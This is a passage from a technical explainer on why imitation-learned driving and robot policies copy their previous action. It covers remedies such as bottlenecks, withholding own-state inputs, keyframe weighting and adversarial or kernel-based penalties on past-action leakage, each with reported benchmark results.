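It isn't obvious why this should work. The previous action is only a few numbers and predicts the next action very well, so a bottleneck should keep it. Wen and colleagues suggest only that limiting description length encourages the network to drop nuisance information. Park and colleagues object that compression removes information irrelevant to the expert's action, whereas a misleading variable is strongly correlated with that action.

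A related compression method was tested on four Atari games with the previous action printed on the screen. It raised the score in Pong from 3.2 to 8.2, compared with 14.2 for OREO, and it beat OREO in CrazyClimber. It made little difference in the other two games. The robot results are real gains, but an engineer can't assume that the bottleneck removed the previous action, and should check by probing the features for it.

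A recurrent network also has limited room for the past, because it reads observations one at a time and carries forward only a summary. Wen and colleagues noted that this summary could act as a natural bottleneck, but their recurrent policy scored 190 on Walker2D, less than a third of history cloning's score, and −311 on Ant. Nothing in the training discourages the network from filling the summary with the previous action.

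### The vehicle's own state in planners

Many driving systems use a planner, a network that receives the positions of surrounding vehicles from a separate perception system and outputs a path for the next few seconds. Its inputs usually include the car's own speed, acceleration and steering angle, and often its past motion.

In *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested which of these inputs a planner should have. They used nuPlan, a simulation benchmark built from 1,300 hours of human driving in four cities. It scores drives from 0 to 100 on criteria such as traffic rules, comfort and progress. The other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react to the planner's car. All the planners in the table received the other vehicles' movements over the previous two seconds, and differed only in their inputs about their own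 car.

| Information about the planner's own car | Score on recordings | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past motion | 90.28 | 61.02 | 59.85 |
| Position and heading only | 81.13 | 85.99 | 79.38 |
| Position, heading, speed | 86.42 | 81.32 | 75.75 |
| The same plus acceleration | 87.71 | 81.76 | 74.51 |
| The same plus steering angle | 88.45 | 83.32 | 77.52 |
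| All of these, with state dropout | 87.07 | 86.48 | 80.59 |

The planner with past motion had the best score on recordings but by far the worst in both closed-loop tests. Removing the past motion raised the score with replayed traffic by more than 20 points. Also removing the speed, acceleration and steering angle added a few more. This surprised Cheng and colleagues because some situations are fundamentally ambiguous without the planner's speed as an input.

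One diagnostic test changed only the steering angle in the input to a planner with the full state, from 0.15 to 0.5 radians, during a left turn. The planned path left the road. Even without past frames, the planner was extending the current steering instead of following the lane.

Their remedy resembles Bansal and colleagues' dropout, but it drops speed, acceleration and steering angle instead of the trail. Each quantity enters the network as a separate item, and during training they delete each one, except position and heading, with a fixed probability. With this state dropout, the full-state planner matched or slightly beat the planner that knew only its position and heading, and it scored much better on recordings. On a harder set of scenes, it was 4 points ahead with replayed traffic but about 1.5 points behind with reacting traffic.

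The case for withholding speed also depends on the rest of the training. The planners above were trained with small random shifts of the car's starting state, and the map was then re-centred on the shifted car. Without those two steps, the planner given only position and heading scored 71.86 with replayed traffic, and the one also given speed and acceleration scored 80.67. Speed was useful until the planners were trained to recover from small deviations. The planner given past motion scored about 65 with or without such changes to its training data.

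### Driving and flight systems since 2025

Designers continue to remove own-state inputs one at a time. *Beyond Planning* (2026) leaves acceleration out of the state that its driving network receives, because acceleration effectively encodes the previous command. This choice followed a failure during upshifts, which briefly interrupt the engine's torque and lower the measured acceleration. The network copied the low value, which kept the car's acceleration low. The network now receives only forward speed and yaw rate (how fast the car is turning).

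Withholding one input may just lead the policy to copy another. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), the policy controls a drone and copies its last velocity command. Without that command, it relies on the measured velocity, which is nearly the same number once the drone has responded. The measured velocity is hard to withhold as well from a vehicle in agile flight. One of the paper's training recipes is state dropout.

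*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) keeps the inputs describing the car's own state but processes them in a separate branch from the scene. It reports less reliance on the shortcut and leading results on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings. However, the planner with past motion also scored best on recordings in Cheng and colleagues' comparison.

Newer closed-loop results suggest that own-state inputs harm mainly policies that learn from recordings alone. Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) note in *DriveMLP* that Diffusion Planner, a recent imitation-based planner, loses nearly 10 points in closed-loop driving when given additional own-state inputs. Their own planner receives speed, acceleration, steering angle and yaw rate, but it learns by driving in a simulator, with a reward for staying close to the expert's recorded position and speed. On nuPlan with reactive traffic,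 it scored 86.51, against 32.36 for the same network trained by behavioural cloning.

Canevaro and colleagues found that inputs describing the car's own state helped the planner trained in the simulator and hurt planners trained on recordings. This is probably because the previous action in simulator training was chosen by the policy itself. If the policy repeats a bad action, the car moves away from the expert's path and the reward falls, so the policy can learn to use its speed without learning to maintain it.

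## Giving more weight to moments when the expert changes action

Withholding past frames makes copying harder, but it also hides whether a vehicle ahead is braking. In 2021, Wen and colleagues kept the observation history and gave more weight during training to keyframes, the few moments when the expert's earlier actions don't predict the next one. With this weighting, copying no longer leads to a low training loss.

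### When copying has the lower loss

The method starts from a comparison of two policies. One is a copying rule that is exactly right on ordinary frames and has a squared error of 1 at every keyframe. If keyframes make up a fraction ε of the recordings, the rule's average error is ε. The other is the policy that would earn the most reward when it acts. Its average error on the same recordings is E. Training prefers the copying rule whenever

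E > ε

E is above zero because even the policy that acts best rarely reproduces every recorded action. The demonstrations may be noisy, the network may be unable to represent the expert exactly, and the actions that earn the most reward may differ a little from the expert's.

The inequality treats all errors at keyframes as equal in size, although real ones vary. Wen and colleagues also assume that the network can easily learn the copying rule, and that there are enough recordings for training and held-out errors to agree. They describe the argument as "not fully rigorous or comprehensive". Even if the inequality holds, training might find a third policy that drives better than the copying rule and has a lower error.

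Giving keyframes more weight can change which policy has the lower average error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a recording has 1,000 frames, including 10 keyframes. The copying rule has a squared error of 1 on each keyframe and 0 elsewhere, while a responsive policy has a squared error of 0.03 on every frame. With equal weights, the copying rule has the lower average error, at 10/1,000, or 0.010. If each keyframe counts five times, the copying rule's average rises to 50/(990 + 50), or about 0.048, while the responsive policy's stays at 0.03. The responsive policy has the lower average once the keyframe weight is just above 3.

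### From prediction errors to weights

Recordings don't come with their keyframes marked. To find them, the method builds a copying rule and looks for the frames where it fails:

1. Train a small two-layer network ψ to predict the expert's action from the expert's past actions alone, without any images.
2. Compute the action prediction error of every frame, (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)². If there are few recordings, use cross-validation, so that ψ never scores a frame it was trained on.
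3. Turn each error into a weight wₜ that never falls as the error rises.
4. Train the policy π on the observation histories õₜ by minimizing the sum of wₜ(π(õₜ) − aₜ)².

At a traffic light, for example, the frame where the expert sets off on green gets a large error and therefore a large weight.

Wen and colleagues tried two ways of turning errors into weights. Step weights are 5 for the 10% of frames with the largest errors and 1 for all others. Softmax weights rise exponentially with the error, at a rate set by a temperature parameter, and add up to 1 within each training batch.

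The first three steps took less than 15 minutes on the largest dataset, and engineers can reuse the weights for any number of policies. The finished policy runs exactly as one trained with history cloning does.

Step weights always select a tenth of the frames, however often the expert changes action. With a weight of 5, that tenth carries about 36% of the total weight. Selecting too many frames weakens the effect. In the invented example, 90 ordinary frames would be upweighted along with the 10 keyframes, which would raise the weight needed to defeat the copying rule from about 3.1 to 3.9.

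### Results in CARLA and on simulated robots

Wen and colleagues trained each policy from three random starting points. In the table, NoCrash results are the percentage of drives in dense traffic that the policy completed, and the robot results are the rewards earned by policies that take camera images as input. The number after ± is the standard deviation.

| Test | Single-frame cloning | History cloning | Step weights | Softmax weights |
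|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoCrash, speed given | 42.7 ± 8.7 | 33.0 ± 4.2 | 43.4 ± 0.8 | not reported |
| NoCrash, speed withheld | 9.2 ± 2.4 | 25.7 ± 1.0 | 36.8 ± 5.8 | not reported |
| Hopper | 601 ± 168 | 740 ± 35 | 905 ± 135 | 951 ± 117 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 ± 5 | 615 ± 41 | 470 ± 205 | 819 ± 96 |
| Walker2D | 481 ± 40 | 614 ± 107 | 654 ± 53 | 769 ± 97 |

With the speed reading, the weights recovered the ten points that history cloning had lost to single-frame cloning, but added no measurable gain beyond that. The test without speed is more convincing because the policy needs its history there. Completed drives rose by 11 points, and collisions over the 100 drives fell from about 61 to 45. The method also completed more drives than DAgger with 120,000 expert labels (35.2% with speed and 28.3% without).

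Softmax weights beat history cloning on all three robots, although the gains on Hopper and Walker2D were less than two standard deviations. The weights also helped when the policy received joint positions instead of images, raising reward from 293 to 641 on Hopper, from 820 to 1,023 on HalfCheetah and from 592 to 1,460 on Walker2D.

In a simpler test, a car had to drive along a straight road with one traffic light. With history cloning, the car sometimes stopped at a seemingly random place and didn't start again. The weights removed those failures, but the success rate rose only from 95.1% to 97.8% because the task was already easy.

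Wen and colleagues chose the weights and temperatures by comparing closed-loop scores, so the reported gains are probably somewhat optimistic. An engineer who can't safely run the policy couldn't tune the method this way. In CARLA with speed, weights of 4, 5 and 6 gave success rates of 41.9%, 43.4% and 41.3%, so the exact value matters little within that narrow range.

### Errors at keyframes and elsewhere

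When the policy received speed as an input, the weights reduced its held-out error at keyframes from 0.048 to 0.037 but raised its error on the other frames from 0.010 to 0.013. As a result, its overall held-out loss rose from 0.0140 to 0.0154. The policy drove at least as well as single-frame cloning, even though single-frame cloning had a lower loss of 0.0146.

Weighting the held-out loss in the same way reverses this order. If each keyframe counts five times, the reported errors give weighted losses of about 0.0216 for the keyframe method, 0.0225 for single-frame cloning and 0.0237 for history cloning. The policies' driving scores rank them in the same order. Three policies are too few to establish that the weighted loss predicts driving, but calculating it takes little computation and requires only recordings.

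The results without speed are harder to explain. There, the keyframe method had a lower error than history cloning on both kinds of frame. Its unweighted error on the training data was also lower (0.0167 against 0.0217), even though history cloning was the one trained without weights. This doesn't fit the inequality, in which the policy learns to copy because copying has the lower loss.

Wen and colleagues suggest that the weights help the optimizer avoid a shortcut and reach a better solution. If so, copying depends partly on what the network learns first, and weighting could help even where the inequality doesn't hold. Another possible explanation is that they trained their CARLA policies on absolute error but reported squared error, so history cloning may still have had lower absolute error.

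Results on two of the tests for copying also improved. When the policy drove, its disagreement with the expert program fell from 0.11 to 0.07 with speed as an input and from 0.40 to 0.16 without it. Its actions also became harder to predict from its own past actions. In CARLA without speed, the prediction error rose from 0.0074 to 0.0131, much closer to the expert's 0.0160. On Walker2D with images, the error rose only from 0.0074 to 0.0085, while the expert's was 0.0247. Either the policy still copied a good deal on Walker2D, or much of its gap from the expert came from averaging over noisy actions.

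### Other ways to choose frames

Keyframes are rare, and machine learning has standard methods for giving more weight to rare or difficult examples. Wen and colleagues tested three of these methods on the dense NoCrash drives, and all three did worse than no weighting.

| How training weights the frames | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| By action prediction error (step weights) | 43.4% | 36.8% |
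| Equally (history cloning) | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| By generic changepoint detection | 28.7% | 20.0% |
| By rarity of the action | 20.3% | 14.7% |
| By boosting | 3.0% | 10.0% |

Wen and colleagues say little about why the alternatives failed, but the way each one works suggests some reasons. Generic changepoint detection flags moments when the statistical pattern of a series shifts. It may flag a steering angle that grows steadily at the start of a bend, although past actions predict it well. It may also miss a brief touch of the brake that a copying rule fails to predict, because the touch doesn't start a new pattern. Wen and colleagues argue that the detector should be tied directly to the copying rule, because its purpose is to find the frames where copying fails.

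The rarity method sorts the expert's actions into six groups, intended to match going straight, turning left, turning right, accelerating, slowing down and parking. It weights each frame in inverse proportion to the size of its group. A rare action isn't necessarily a change of action, though. Frames in the middle of a long right turn get high weights, even though copying the previous action predicts the expert's action there almost perfectly. When the car sets off at a green light, the expert may use an amount of throttle that is common in the recordings, so the most important frame gets little extra weight.

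Boosting trains a series of policies, each time raising the weight of the frames the previous policy got wrong. But a policy can get a frame wrong for reasons unrelated to copying, such as an unclear image or a noisy label. The weights also build up from round to round and can become extreme. When given the speed reading, the boosted policy averaged 1.9 km/h and got about a tenth of the way to its goals. All three alternatives had fewer collisions than history cloning, but they also drove more slowly, so having fewer collisions is weak evidence that they drove carefully.

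### Where the weighting goes wrong

If the weights are too flat, the policy behaves much like history cloning, and if they are too steep, it learns the keyframes at the expense of everything else. Wen and colleagues found that with a very high step weight, the car sometimes failed even to stay in its lane. Lane keeping consists mostly of small, predictable corrections, and the frames that contain them lose influence as keyframes gain weight.

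Step weights also hurt on HalfCheetah, where the average reward fell from 615 to 470 and varied a great deal between the three runs. The expert's actions on this robot are hard to predict nearly all the time, with an average action prediction error of 0.098, about eleven times as high as on Hopper, so a cut-off at the top 10% probably separates frames that hardly differ. HalfCheetah also had only 1,000 training examples, against 20,000 for each of the other two robots, so roughly 100 frames carried about a third of the total training weight. Softmax weights, which have no sharp cut-off, did much better.

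Noisy labels are another danger. If a driver's hand slips, no copying rule could have predicted the recorded action, so the method gives the mistake a high weight. Wen and colleagues raised this possibility but had not seen it happen. Their main experiments used programs and trained networks as experts, which don't slip as people do, so the risk is probably greater with human recordings.

### Change-based weighting in driving since 2025

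Keyframes remain rare even in recordings designed for variety. The collection procedure in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* balances left turns, right turns and straight drives at junctions. But each recording lasts 30 seconds and mostly shows the car approaching or leaving the junction. About 89% of the training windows still show straight driving, and the brake is on in only 2.0%. Balancing whole recordings therefore doesn't balance the frames that determine the loss.

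The same paper discards windows in which no steering direction covers at least 60% of the frames, and notes that this removes some entries into turns. That is the opposite of keyframe weighting, but the effect is probably small, because each window has five frames and any window with only two directions passes.

*RedLight-VLA* (2026) resembles the 2021 method. It gives ordinary driving samples a weight of 1 and rare braking or launching samples a higher weight, up to a fixed maximum. Simple tests on the car's recorded future speed and acceleration identify the rare samples, so nobody has to label them. A stop followed by a launch at the same junction gets more weight than either alone. Unlike action prediction error, these tests don't measure whether the manoeuvre was predictable from past actions, so they can also select long, steady braking that a policy could predict correctly by copying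 its previous action.

Engineers can get a similar effect by drawing some samples more often. *SimLingo* (2025) sorts its driving data into buckets and samples from each. Five buckets cover different amounts of acceleration and braking, including one for starting from a stop. Others cover steering and hazards such as red lights and pedestrians, and one draws from the whole dataset to keep some uneventful driving. The paper's stated reason is to save computation, because the policy learns straight driving early and gains little from more of it. But the buckets also raise the training loss of a policy that copies a standstill.

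Weighting actions by rarity did badly in 2021, but it did better in a later study. *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) estimates how common each action is in a small set of CARLA recordings and gives rare actions more weight. On the first training route, the rarest action is the short burst of acceleration after a light turns green. By the end of training, the weighted policy drove the ten routes in its training town without an infraction, while plain cloning had an average driving score of 81, below the expert's maximum score.

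The two results don't necessarily conflict. When the rarest action occurs just as the light changes, weighting by rarity and weighting by surprise select the same frame. In a dataset with many long turns, the two methods would select different frames, and weighting by rarity would emphasize the wrong ones. The later test also used few demonstrations and routes in the training town, so it can't show that weighting by rarity works as well in varied traffic.

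### Pauses, slow motion and sustained force in robot data

Robot engineers often take a cruder approach and delete frames in which nothing changes, which is equivalent to giving them a weight of zero. *SCAP* (2026) removes a step from its demonstrations when every joint moves less than 0.0001 radians and the gripper width changes by less than 0.0001 metres. *Practice Makes Policies* (2026) uses a larger threshold of 0.001 on the joint positions to remove pauses while a vision-language model selects what the robot should do next.

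Deleting every stationary frame makes sense when pauses are an accident of how the engineers recorded the data. It would be a poor rule for driving, where waiting is often the right action, because the policy would see few examples of waiting at a red light.

Precise robot work has a similar problem. In *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, Chen, Brakel and colleagues (2025) studied simulated two-armed robots that stopped moving partway through a task. Idling occurred in 84.9% of the base policy's failures. They removed small actions from the training data and had the policy carry out longer sequences of actions between observations. Idling then occurred in only 3.5% of failures, but success often fell, even after extensive tuning. They think success fell because people make small movements at difficult moments, such as just before a grasp, so deleting those movements makes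 the policy less precise.

The cause of a failure is also hard to infer from idling. A robot may stop because it repeats its last action, because it has learned a human's hesitation, or because it has reached an unfamiliar position. In a real connector-insertion task, Chen and colleagues saw idling in 90% of failures even though the training data contained no pauses. Reweighting the recordings might not have helped there.

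If slow movements matter, engineers can give them more weight instead of deleting them. In *AttenA+*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) raised the weight of slow frames, though they removed completely motionless ones from their real-robot data. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, the success rate rose from 97.1% to 98.6%. On a real robot arm, successes rose from 185 to 194 in 200 trials.

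Their tests also confirm that steep weights are risky. On one group of LIBERO tasks, they tried four formulas for turning speed into weight. All four beat the baseline by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points when weights were capped at 2, but fell below it by up to 2.3 points when the cap was 5. Peng and colleagues attribute the losses to unstable training and too much emphasis on noisy, slow actions. They note that their rule would fail in tasks such as table tennis, where the critical movement is fast.

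*Reading Geometric Anchors* (2026) guards against extreme weights in several ways. Like boosting, it gives more weight where the policy's error is high, but it averages the error over broad stages of a task so that one bad label can't dominate. It then mixes these weights with equal weights, which keeps each stage's weight between 0.6 and 3 before a final rescaling. It also applies no weights for the first 200 training updates, when the error estimates are more erratic.

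The largest recent gains come from a method in which changes are only one ingredient. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State-as-Action*, compared what a human operator commanded a robot to do with how the robot actually moved. When an operator pushes a plug into a socket, the command can keep asking for movement while friction holds the plug still. The size of this gap, and how long it lasts, indicate how much effort the operator is asking for. Each frame's weight is

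w = 1 + γ(½P + ¼S + ¼C)

P measures delayed progress, S measures sustained effort, and C measures changes in effort. The method limits the bracketed term to between 0 and 1, and γ sets how much extra weight a frame can receive. The table compares these weights with equal weighting of the same recorded commands.

| Task on a real two-armed robot | Equal weights | Weighted | Trials per method |
|---|---|---|---|
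| Cable insertion | 60.0% | 94.3% | 35 |
| Connector mating | 33.3% | 73.3% | 30 |
| Package transfer | 80.0% | 83.3% | 30 |

The two insertion gains are large, but the gain in package transfer is a single extra success. Li and colleagues did not test the three ingredients separately, so we can't tell how much the changes in effort contributed. They also left the average weight above 1, which increases the overall loss as well as changing which moments count most.

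Their insertion tasks also include a case that keyframe weighting would miss. While the operator pushes steadily against friction, the command barely changes, so a copying rule predicts it well and the frames get no extra weight. But if the policy stops pushing too early, the plug stays half inserted.

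## Removing past-action information from the policy's features

Weighting keyframes increases the training loss for copying, but information about the previous action can stay in the policy's features, where later layers can use it. Wen and colleagues proposed removing this information in 2020, and Seo and colleagues pursued the same goal in 2023 with a statistical penalty. Both methods keep the full observation history as input and learn from recordings alone.

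If one input is withheld, the policy can still copy its previous action using another, as the drone did in *Aero-VPA*. A penalty on the features applies to information about the previous action from any input.

### An encoder, a decoder and an adversary

The 2020 method divides the policy into an encoder E and a decoder F, as the information bottleneck does, and adds an adversary D, a network that predicts the expert's previous action from the encoder's features. Training adjusts the adversary to reduce its prediction error and the encoder to increase that error. The engineer discards the adversary after training, so it does not slow the finished policy.

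The simplest adversary tries to predict the previous action from the features alone. If it does no better than guessing, the features contain nothing about the previous action that it can find. But the expert's current action is usually almost the same as the previous one, so removing all information about the previous action leaves very little about the current one.

Removing all information about the previous action from the features can make a policy much less accurate. Suppose a driver only brakes or accelerates, does each half the time, and repeats the previous action 95% of the time. The driver then accelerates 5% of the time after braking and 95% of the time after accelerating. If the features contain nothing about the previous action, the decoder has to output "accelerate" as often after braking as after accelerating, so it can match the driver at most 55% of the time, even when the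 traffic light is clearly visible.

### Giving the adversary the current action

Wen and colleagues' solution was to give the adversary, which they call a target-conditioned adversary, the expert's current action as a second input. The adversary then already has whatever the current action reveals about the previous one, so the encoder gains nothing by removing that information from the features and is penalized only for any further information they contain about the previous action.

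Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. In the example, the uncertainty about the previous action is 1 bit. Knowing the current action reduces this to −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 = 0.286 bits. The table shows how much uncertainty about the previous action remains for an ideal adversary of each kind.

| What the features encode | Decoder's best accuracy | Adversary with features only | Adversary that also has the current action |
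|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1 bit | 0.286 bits |
| Current action | 100% | 0.286 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Previous action | 95% | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The encoder's training rewards features that leave the adversary uncertain about the previous action. With the simple adversary, features that encode the correct action score much worse than features that encode nothing. With the conditioned adversary, the two score the same, because this adversary is already given the correct action. Both adversaries fully penalise features that encode the previous action.

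The conditioned adversary can still penalize useful information. If the features record that the light has just turned green, and the expert is now accelerating, the adversary can infer that the expert was braking a moment ago. A driver can get by knowing only that the light is green. But a robot without velocity sensors has to estimate its speed by comparing frames, and that speed depends partly on the last force it applied.

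### The training objective

The full method also includes the information bottleneck. The objective is

min over E and F, max over D, of the average of L(F(eₜ), aₜ) + λ · KL(p(eₜ) ‖ N(0, I)) − α · L(D(μₜ, aₜ), aₜ₋₁)

L is the squared error, and eₜ is a random draw from p(eₜ), the normal distribution with mean μₜ that the encoder outputs. The first term is the ordinary imitation loss. The second is the bottleneck, with weight λ = 0.001. The third, which is subtracted, is the adversary's error in predicting the previous action, with weight α = 2. The adversary therefore raises the total by reducing its error, while the encoder lowers the total by increasing that error.

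Training runs for 300,000 rounds. In each round, on a batch of 64 examples, one update adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the objective, and another adjusts the adversary to raise it. To keep training stable, Wen and colleagues tuned the adversary's learning rate for each robot and, on four of the six, added noise to the adversary's input features.

In practice, they first trained the encoder against the adversary, then added the bottleneck and trained without the adversary. If the encoder keeps changing in the second stage, nothing in the loss directly stops past-action information from returning.

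### Results on six simulated robots

Wen and colleagues tested the method on the six MuJoCo robots with velocities hidden. The table gives the average reward over five training runs, with the standard deviation after the ±.

| Robot | History cloning | Unconditioned adversary and bottleneck | Conditioned adversary only | Conditioned adversary and bottleneck | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,750 ± 146 | 1,629 ± 287 | 1,970 ± 107 | 2,150 ± 34 | 2,348 |
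| Hopper | 293 ± 83 | 322 ± 74 | 683 ± 132 | 1,086 ± 262 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 565 ± 80 | 607 ± 58 | 696 ± 48 | 671 ± 61 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −64 ± 4 | −55 ± 3 | −57 ± 4 | −54 ± 4 | −10 |
| Walker2D | 592 ± 124 | 1,310 ± 333 | 929 ± 266 | 1,296 ± 288 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | 820 ± 60 | 795 ± 398 | 1,260 ± 44 | 1,250 ± 42 | 1,336 |

The full method closed 83% of the gap between history cloning and the expert on HalfCheetah, 67% on Ant, 53% on Hopper and 38% on Walker2D. The Walker2D agent, which had fallen over its own stiff knee, now walked with both legs.

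Humanoid improved by only 106, which closed about 2% of the gap and isn't much larger than the variation between runs. DAgger with 500,000 expert queries reached only 812 on this robot, so copying is probably not the main obstacle there.

Giving the adversary the current action made a large difference on Hopper, Ant and HalfCheetah. On HalfCheetah, the unconditioned adversary did no better than history cloning and varied greatly from run to run, which is consistent with the argument that it destroys useful information. The two adversaries performed about equally well on Walker2D and Reacher. Because the weight α is finite, even the unconditioned adversary lets the encoder keep some past-action information if that lowers the imitation loss enough.

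Wen and colleagues conclude that the conditioned adversary is the most important part of their method. The evidence for this is good on Hopper but weaker on Ant, Walker2D and HalfCheetah, where the bottleneck alone did about as well as the conditioned adversary alone.

### Changes in the features and in held-out loss

Wen and colleagues tested whether the adversary had removed the information by training a new probe on Hopper to predict the previous action. Given the current action and the features of the policy trained with the conditioned adversary, the probe had an error of 0.00597, compared with 0.00038 for the features of history cloning and 0.0050 for the current action alone. The standard deviation was 0.00132, so the features of the adversarially trained policy did not measurably improve the prediction.

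An adversary may fail to predict the previous action from the encoder's features even though they still contain that information in a form this particular adversary can't decode. A separate, newly trained probe is a partial check for this.

The features also lost some information that predicts the current action. On Hopper, the held-out loss was 0.00089 for history cloning, 0.00948 with the conditioned adversary and 0.01462 with the unconditioned one. An appendix gives 0.0049 for history cloning and 0.0087 for the full method, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

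Held-out loss rose on all six robots. On Walker2D, it rose from 0.0136 to 0.0229 while the reward more than doubled. A method that worked by reducing overfitting should have lowered this loss, so the result supports the view that the adversary removed a shortcut. An engineer who chose between the two policies by held-out loss would pick the worse one for every robot.

The policies' actions became harder to predict from their own past actions. On Hopper, the action prediction error rose from 0.00107 to 0.00226, close to the 0.00255 of the control policy that saw the full state but no history. On Walker2D it rose from 0.0046 to 0.0307, above the expert's 0.0247, and on Reacher it reached about twice the expert's value. The policies' actions were therefore more erratic than the expert's on these two robots, where a further increase in the error would not be an improvement.

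### Images and imperfect experts

Wen and colleagues wrote that "the improvement in image-based experiments is not significant yet" and called causal confusion in image-based control an open question. A reviewer of their paper had noted that the method didn't look significantly better than history cloning on Walker2D with pixels. The reviewer also pointed out that the policy wasn't trained end to end on those pixels, and that the tasks were only partly observed because the researchers had hidden the velocities.

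Another reviewer worried that the demonstrations were too clean, since the expert was a trained network acting in a deterministic simulator. In reply, the researchers made new recordings in which the expert acted at random 10% of the time. On HalfCheetah, the reward was 154 ± 82 with the method and 97 ± 29 with history cloning. On Reacher, it was −61 ± 10 with the method and −68 ± 3 with history cloning. They also tried two Atari games, using a separate network to compress the images first. In Enduro, the method scored 27, history cloning 24 and the expert 52. In UpNDown, the scores were 54, 50 and 64. The method did better in all four tests, but none of the differences is large compared with the variation between runs.

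### The same goal as a statistical condition

Seo and colleagues call their method Past Action Leakage Regularization. It takes the independence condition from their test for copying and applies it to the features φₜ instead of the policy's action:

φₜ ⊥ expert's aₜ₋₁ | expert's aₜ

The policy computes its action from the features alone, so if the features meet the condition, the action does too. But the action can meet the condition even when the features don't. For example, a policy that always brakes meets the condition for actions, although its features may contain a perfect record of the past. Seo and colleagues also tried penalizing the action directly. With two frames on Walker2D, this scored 58.5, compared with 79.8 for penalizing the features, on a scale where the expert gets about 100. Penalizing the features gave the higher average in seven of eight robot settings, though the two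 versions were nearly tied on Ant.

They measure leakage, the amount by which features violate the condition, as conditional mutual information:

I(aₜ₋₁; φₜ | aₜ) = H(aₜ₋₁ | aₜ) − H(aₜ₋₁ | φₜ, aₜ)

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term depends only on the recordings and is 0.286 bits in the braking example. The second is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal conditioned adversary. Maximizing the second term brings the leakage to zero, so the 2020 method aims at the same condition. Seo and colleagues object to how that method estimates the second term.

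Their main objection is that a real adversary predicts the previous action less well than an ideal one would, so it underestimates the leakage. The encoder may then lower the penalty by making the adversary's predictions worse without removing the information. Keeping the estimate accurate requires retraining the adversary whenever the encoder changes, which nests one optimization inside another and can make training unstable.

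The adversary is also an extra network that needs its own computation and tuning. Training it on squared error implicitly assumes that the previous action is normally distributed around the adversary's prediction, so it can miss information that the features still contain. For example, a driver's previous action might be hard left, straight ahead or hard right, with left and right equally likely, and the features might reveal only whether the wheel was turned. If we ignore the current action, the guess with the lowest squared error is "straight" whether or not the wheel was turned. The features therefore don't reduce the adversary's error, even though they contain information about the previous action.

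Seo and colleagues also tested a neural estimator of mutual information called MINE. It doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it still needs an extra network and tends to underestimate the leakage.

### How the kernel penalty works

The replacement is a formula that engineers can compute directly from a batch of training examples:

1. Run the encoder on the n observation histories in the batch, and look up the expert's current and previous action for each.
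2. Compare every example with every other. This gives three n × n tables of similarities: K_φ for the features, K_prev for the previous actions and K_cur for the current actions. A Gaussian kernel scores identical values as 1 and distant values as nearly 0.
3. Compute the weights A = (K_cur + nλI)⁻¹ K_cur, where I is the identity matrix and λ is 10⁻⁵. This λ keeps the matrix inversion stable and has nothing to do with the bottleneck. Each column of A shows how to combine the examples in the batch to estimate an average at one particular current action.
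4. Use the weights to compare how features and previous actions occur together with how they would occur together if they were independent at that current action.
5. Multiply the result by a weight α, add it to the imitation loss, and update the encoder and decoder.

The estimator in step 4 is

(1/n) · trace[ Aᵀ(K_φ ⊙ K_prev)A − 2Aᵀ(K_φA ⊙ K_prevA) + (AᵀK_φA) ⊙ (AᵀK_prevA) ]

⊙ means multiplying two tables entry by entry, and the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The three terms have the same form as x² − 2xy + y², where x stands for the joint distribution of features and previous actions, and y for the distribution they would have if they were independent. If x and y match for every current action, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero.

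Only K_φ changes as the encoder learns, because the expert's actions are fixed. According to the slides by Seo and colleagues, the method's advantages are that it needs no nested optimization, no additional network and no assumption about the distribution. It still requires choosing the kernel's width, λ and α.

The main drawback is the size of the tables. Seo and colleagues used batches of 1,024 examples, so each table has about a million entries. The computation needed to invert a table grows with the cube of the batch size, so doubling the batch multiplies it by about eight. Smaller batches need less computation but contain fewer examples with similar current actions, which makes the estimate less reliable. These calculations are needed only during training, and the paper reports no training times.

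### Results of the kernel penalty

Seo and colleagues trained on 30,000 examples for each of four robots with velocities hidden, and on 1,000 examples for the CARLA task carla-lane. For CARLA, a fixed, pretrained image network turned camera frames into features for the policy. Scores range from 0 to 100, and ± gives the standard error over five runs. "Adversary" is their own run of the 2020 method.

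| Task and number of frames | History cloning | Kernel penalty | Adversary | MINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2 | 32.5 ± 2.9 | 42.0 ± 2.4 | 31.9 ± 2.5 | 25.0 ± 1.9 |
| Hopper, 4 | 47.7 ± 3.4 | 58.4 ± 2.8 | 36.9 ± 2.4 | 37.6 ± 3.1 |
| Walker2D, 2 | 53.0 ± 2.7 | 79.8 ± 2.3 | 63.1 ± 2.7 | 58.6 ± 5.5 |
| Walker2D, 4 | 63.2 ± 6.3 | 83.4 ± 5.4 | 81.9 ± 3.3 | 68.7 ± 6.7 |
| HalfCheetah, 2 | 74.1 ± 2.3 | 86.4 ± 1.1 | 78.2 ± 2.8 | 76.3 ± 1.9 |
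| HalfCheetah, 4 | 68.4 ± 2.6 | 79.1 ± 4.3 | 69.9 ± 2.6 | 73.4 ± 2.4 |
| Ant, 2 | 56.3 ± 3.5 | 59.6 ± 3.0 | 51.1 ± 2.2 | 53.9 ± 1.9 |
| Ant, 4 | 64.4 ± 1.8 | 64.6 ± 2.5 | 57.7 ± 1.3 | 56.6 ± 1.8 |
| carla-lane, 3 | 52.5 ± 6.2 | 72.9 ± 2.6 | 57.1 ± 3.1 | 60.1 ± 4.1 |

The kernel penalty had a higher average than history cloning in every row, but it gained practically nothing on Ant with four frames. The 20-point gain in CARLA is encouraging after the poor image results of 2020, though the fixed image network makes this an easier problem than learning from pixels.

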